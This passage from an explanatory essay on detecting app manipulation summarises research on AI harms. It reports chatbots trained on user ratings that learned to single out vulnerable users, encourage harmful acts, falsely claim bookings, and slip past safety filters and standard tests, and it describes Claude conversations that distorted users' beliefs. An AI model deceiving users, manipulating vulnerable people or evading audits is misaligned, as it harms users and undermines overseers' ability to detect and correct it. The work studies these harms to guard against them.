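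Combining regret with the muting test could help. Suppose Ana regrets eight out of ten purchases that followed a notification and only two out of ten that didn't. A bias that operated every evening would make her regret both kinds of purchase about equally often, so this pattern suggests that the messages lead her to buy things she wouldn't otherwise have wanted. The helper should still ask why she regrets a purchase, because the shoes may not have fitted, or she may express regret only because she thinks a responsible person should.

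The best evidence about regret after dealing with an AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values, and for signs that this had actually happened.

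Such signs were rare. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), people appeared to have adopted and relied on a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), they appeared to have acted against their own values. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about the same size, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts of their lives, sometimes with consequences such as lost money and damaged relationships. Most said they still believed these accounts and expressed no regret.

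The contrast is partly a result of the method. Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one of the signs that an action had gone against a person's values, so the people they identified this way naturally regretted their actions. Many of the messages also led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and some senders might have been content with the same words if the messages had worked. The cases without regret are more informative. They show that people can be seriously misled and remain satisfied, because the mistaken belief that harmed them also keeps them from noticing the harm.

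Ratings show a similar pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of a regretted action received a lower share. Ana's assistant can learn much more from her regret about her purchases than from her five-star rating of the app. She may give that rating because she likes what she buys, because she hasn't noticed the influence, or because the company has changed the standard by which she judges.

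When and where people are asked also matters. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a person expressed it in the same conversation, and someone who feels misled by a chatbot may never go back to tell it. They found no confirmed cases of Claude distorting someone's value judgements, but they warn against reading this as proof that there were none. Ana's assistant can ask her again a week or a year later, which isn't possible in a study of single conversations.

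### Whether the system looks for susceptible people

Evidence about the app can make exploitation more or less plausible before anybody looks at Ana. Training an AI on users' approval rewards it for whatever they approve of, and some users may approve of things that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an AI would learn in these conditions by taking a chatbot that already had safety training and training it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

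In one setting, the simulated users were therapy clients tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some clients, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Others were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of the clients were vulnerable, the chatbot learned, without being told to, to recognise them and encourage them, while it treated the others properly. In another setting, it learned to say that it had made a booking when it hadn't, because the user couldn't see the error.

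Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent this by adding ordinary safety training and by using another AI to filter out bad conversations. Both had limited success, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. An auditor who tried the chatbot with 50 randomly chosen clients would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones (0.98⁵⁰). Averages can also hide it. If an app raises purchases by 50 percentage points among 2% of its customers and doesn't affect the rest, its average effect is one percentage point, the same as the shift in votes from eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot one instruction for everybody and did not train it to find the people it could move most, so the small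 average effect they found is weak reassurance about a system that targets those people.

The users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues were simulated, and their descriptions made it almost obvious who was vulnerable. Vulnerability is harder to recognise in real users. Later research with real people supports parts of the story. Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings and found that people sometimes rate conversations highly even when those conversations could harm them. But they also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, choosing the answers that this model scored highest made harmful answers neither much more nor much less common. Raw user approval therefore seems more dangerous as a training signal than this scoring model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless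 answers as well as helpful ones.

Detecting such targeting takes more than the text of a message. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies AI assistants that use customers' vulnerabilities to push them. One of its tests keeps an assistant's pushy reply but changes the sentence in the customer's message that discloses something, and judges then label the new pair. Replies whose label changed make up 4,226 of the 4,810 examples. "This offer ends tonight" may be ordinary salesmanship to one customer but exploitation of another who has just said she panics about missing out. An auditor therefore needs to see the information the app had about each customer as well as the messages it sent.

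If an audit finds that the app targets susceptible people, Ana's assistant should give exploitation more weight from the start. If the audit raised the assistant's odds of steering over bias from even to 4 to 1, the assistant would need only one or two fewer quiet evenings to become confident. It would still need some, because Ana could be one of the 98 in 100 customers whom the app doesn't single out.
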